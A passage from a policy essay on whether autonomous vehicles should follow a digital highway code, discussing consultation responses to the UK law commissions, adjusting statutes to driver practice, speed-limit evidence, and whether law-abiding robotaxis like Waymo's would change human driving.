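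An industry has rewritten the rules of the road in its own favor before, but that doesn't prove the autonomous vehicle industry will. The researchers accept that a digital code could help people outside cars, for instance by enforcing a minimum distance when passing a cyclist. Their argument also counts against learning from drivers, an approach they discuss less, because a car that copies today's drivers reproduces the results of that earlier lobbying, and nobody gets to debate them again.

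Cycling UK (2019), a cyclists' charity, complained in its response to the commissions that discussions of automated driving and its regulation had "routinely excluded" groups representing pedestrians and cyclists.

Developers have objections too. The British motor industry's trade body told the commissions that a digital code could take a long time, delay progress and help latecomers more than companies that had already spent heavily on interpreting the rules. FiveAI, a British developer, wanted the code to set outcomes, such as a maximum risk of harming a pedestrian, and let companies decide how to achieve them. That would suit new technology, but a pedestrian can't tell from a maximum risk whether an approaching car will stop, so the code would still need some plain rules about who goes first.

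### Changing the law where practice is better

If drivers have found a better rule than the one in the statute, legislators can adopt it. Britain, for example, lets drivers cross a double line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, and places that ban crossing could add the same exception. Automated cars could then lawfully pass a stopped delivery truck, and other road users would know to expect it.

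Legislators would have to decide whether a new rule applies to human drivers as well as autonomous vehicles. Most respondents who raised the matter with the Scottish Law Commission and its partner wanted one set of rules for both, because two could cause confusion. A minority thought a single set would waste the technology's abilities. A car that detects traffic in every direction might safely roll through a junction where a person would miss a cyclist. But the cyclist would then have to work out whether a person or a machine was driving to know if the car had to stop, so saving a few seconds is not enough to justify a separate rule.

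Another difficulty with raising a limit to match practice is that drivers then speed up. At the Wrexham sites where the limit went back up from 20 to 30 mph, average speed rose by about a quarter of the increase. If American drivers responded in the same proportion when a 55 mph limit was raised to 64, they would drive about 2 mph faster than they do now, and many would again be over the limit.

Zurich gave the commissions a more encouraging example. Safety improved on the A9 in Scotland after the government raised the speed limit for heavy lorries from 40 to 50 mph. However, average-speed cameras began operating there at the same time, so the higher limit may explain little of the improvement.

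One software developer suggested that companies should codify the current rules before anybody changes them. This is a good approach because engineers who try to code a law soon find where it conflicts with another or gives no sensible answer, and they can bring these cases to the legislature. Until the legislature acts, the car would follow the law as it stands, with exceptions for emergencies, so some passengers would have to wait behind a truck.

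### Whether law-abiding cars would change human driving

Some of this disagreement might matter less if many cars kept to the speed limit, because they would slow everyone else down. On a road with one lane in each direction and no chance to overtake, nobody can go faster than the car in front for long. Suppose one car in ten keeps to the limit and all the others would speed. A driver with ten cars ahead has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being behind at least one that keeps to the limit. On a motorway, the same driver would change lanes to overtake it.

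A cautious car may hold drivers back without changing their habits, and they may speed up again as soon as the road clears. They may also take advantage of its caution. Yu et al. describe people who merge dangerously close in front of automated cars and excuse it by saying that such cars have extra safety features. In research that Yu et al. cite, people also disapproved less of this kind of bullying when the victim was an automated car.

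San Francisco is not an encouraging precedent, because Waymo's cars were among the politest on its streets for years and Waymo eventually adjusted to the other drivers. But Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area by August 2025, far too few to set a norm for the city's drivers. A larger fleet might have more influence, especially if drivers met law-abiding cars at every junction and came to expect a full stop. Drivers would be less likely to form that expectation if each company could make its cars more assertive whenever politeness slowed them down.
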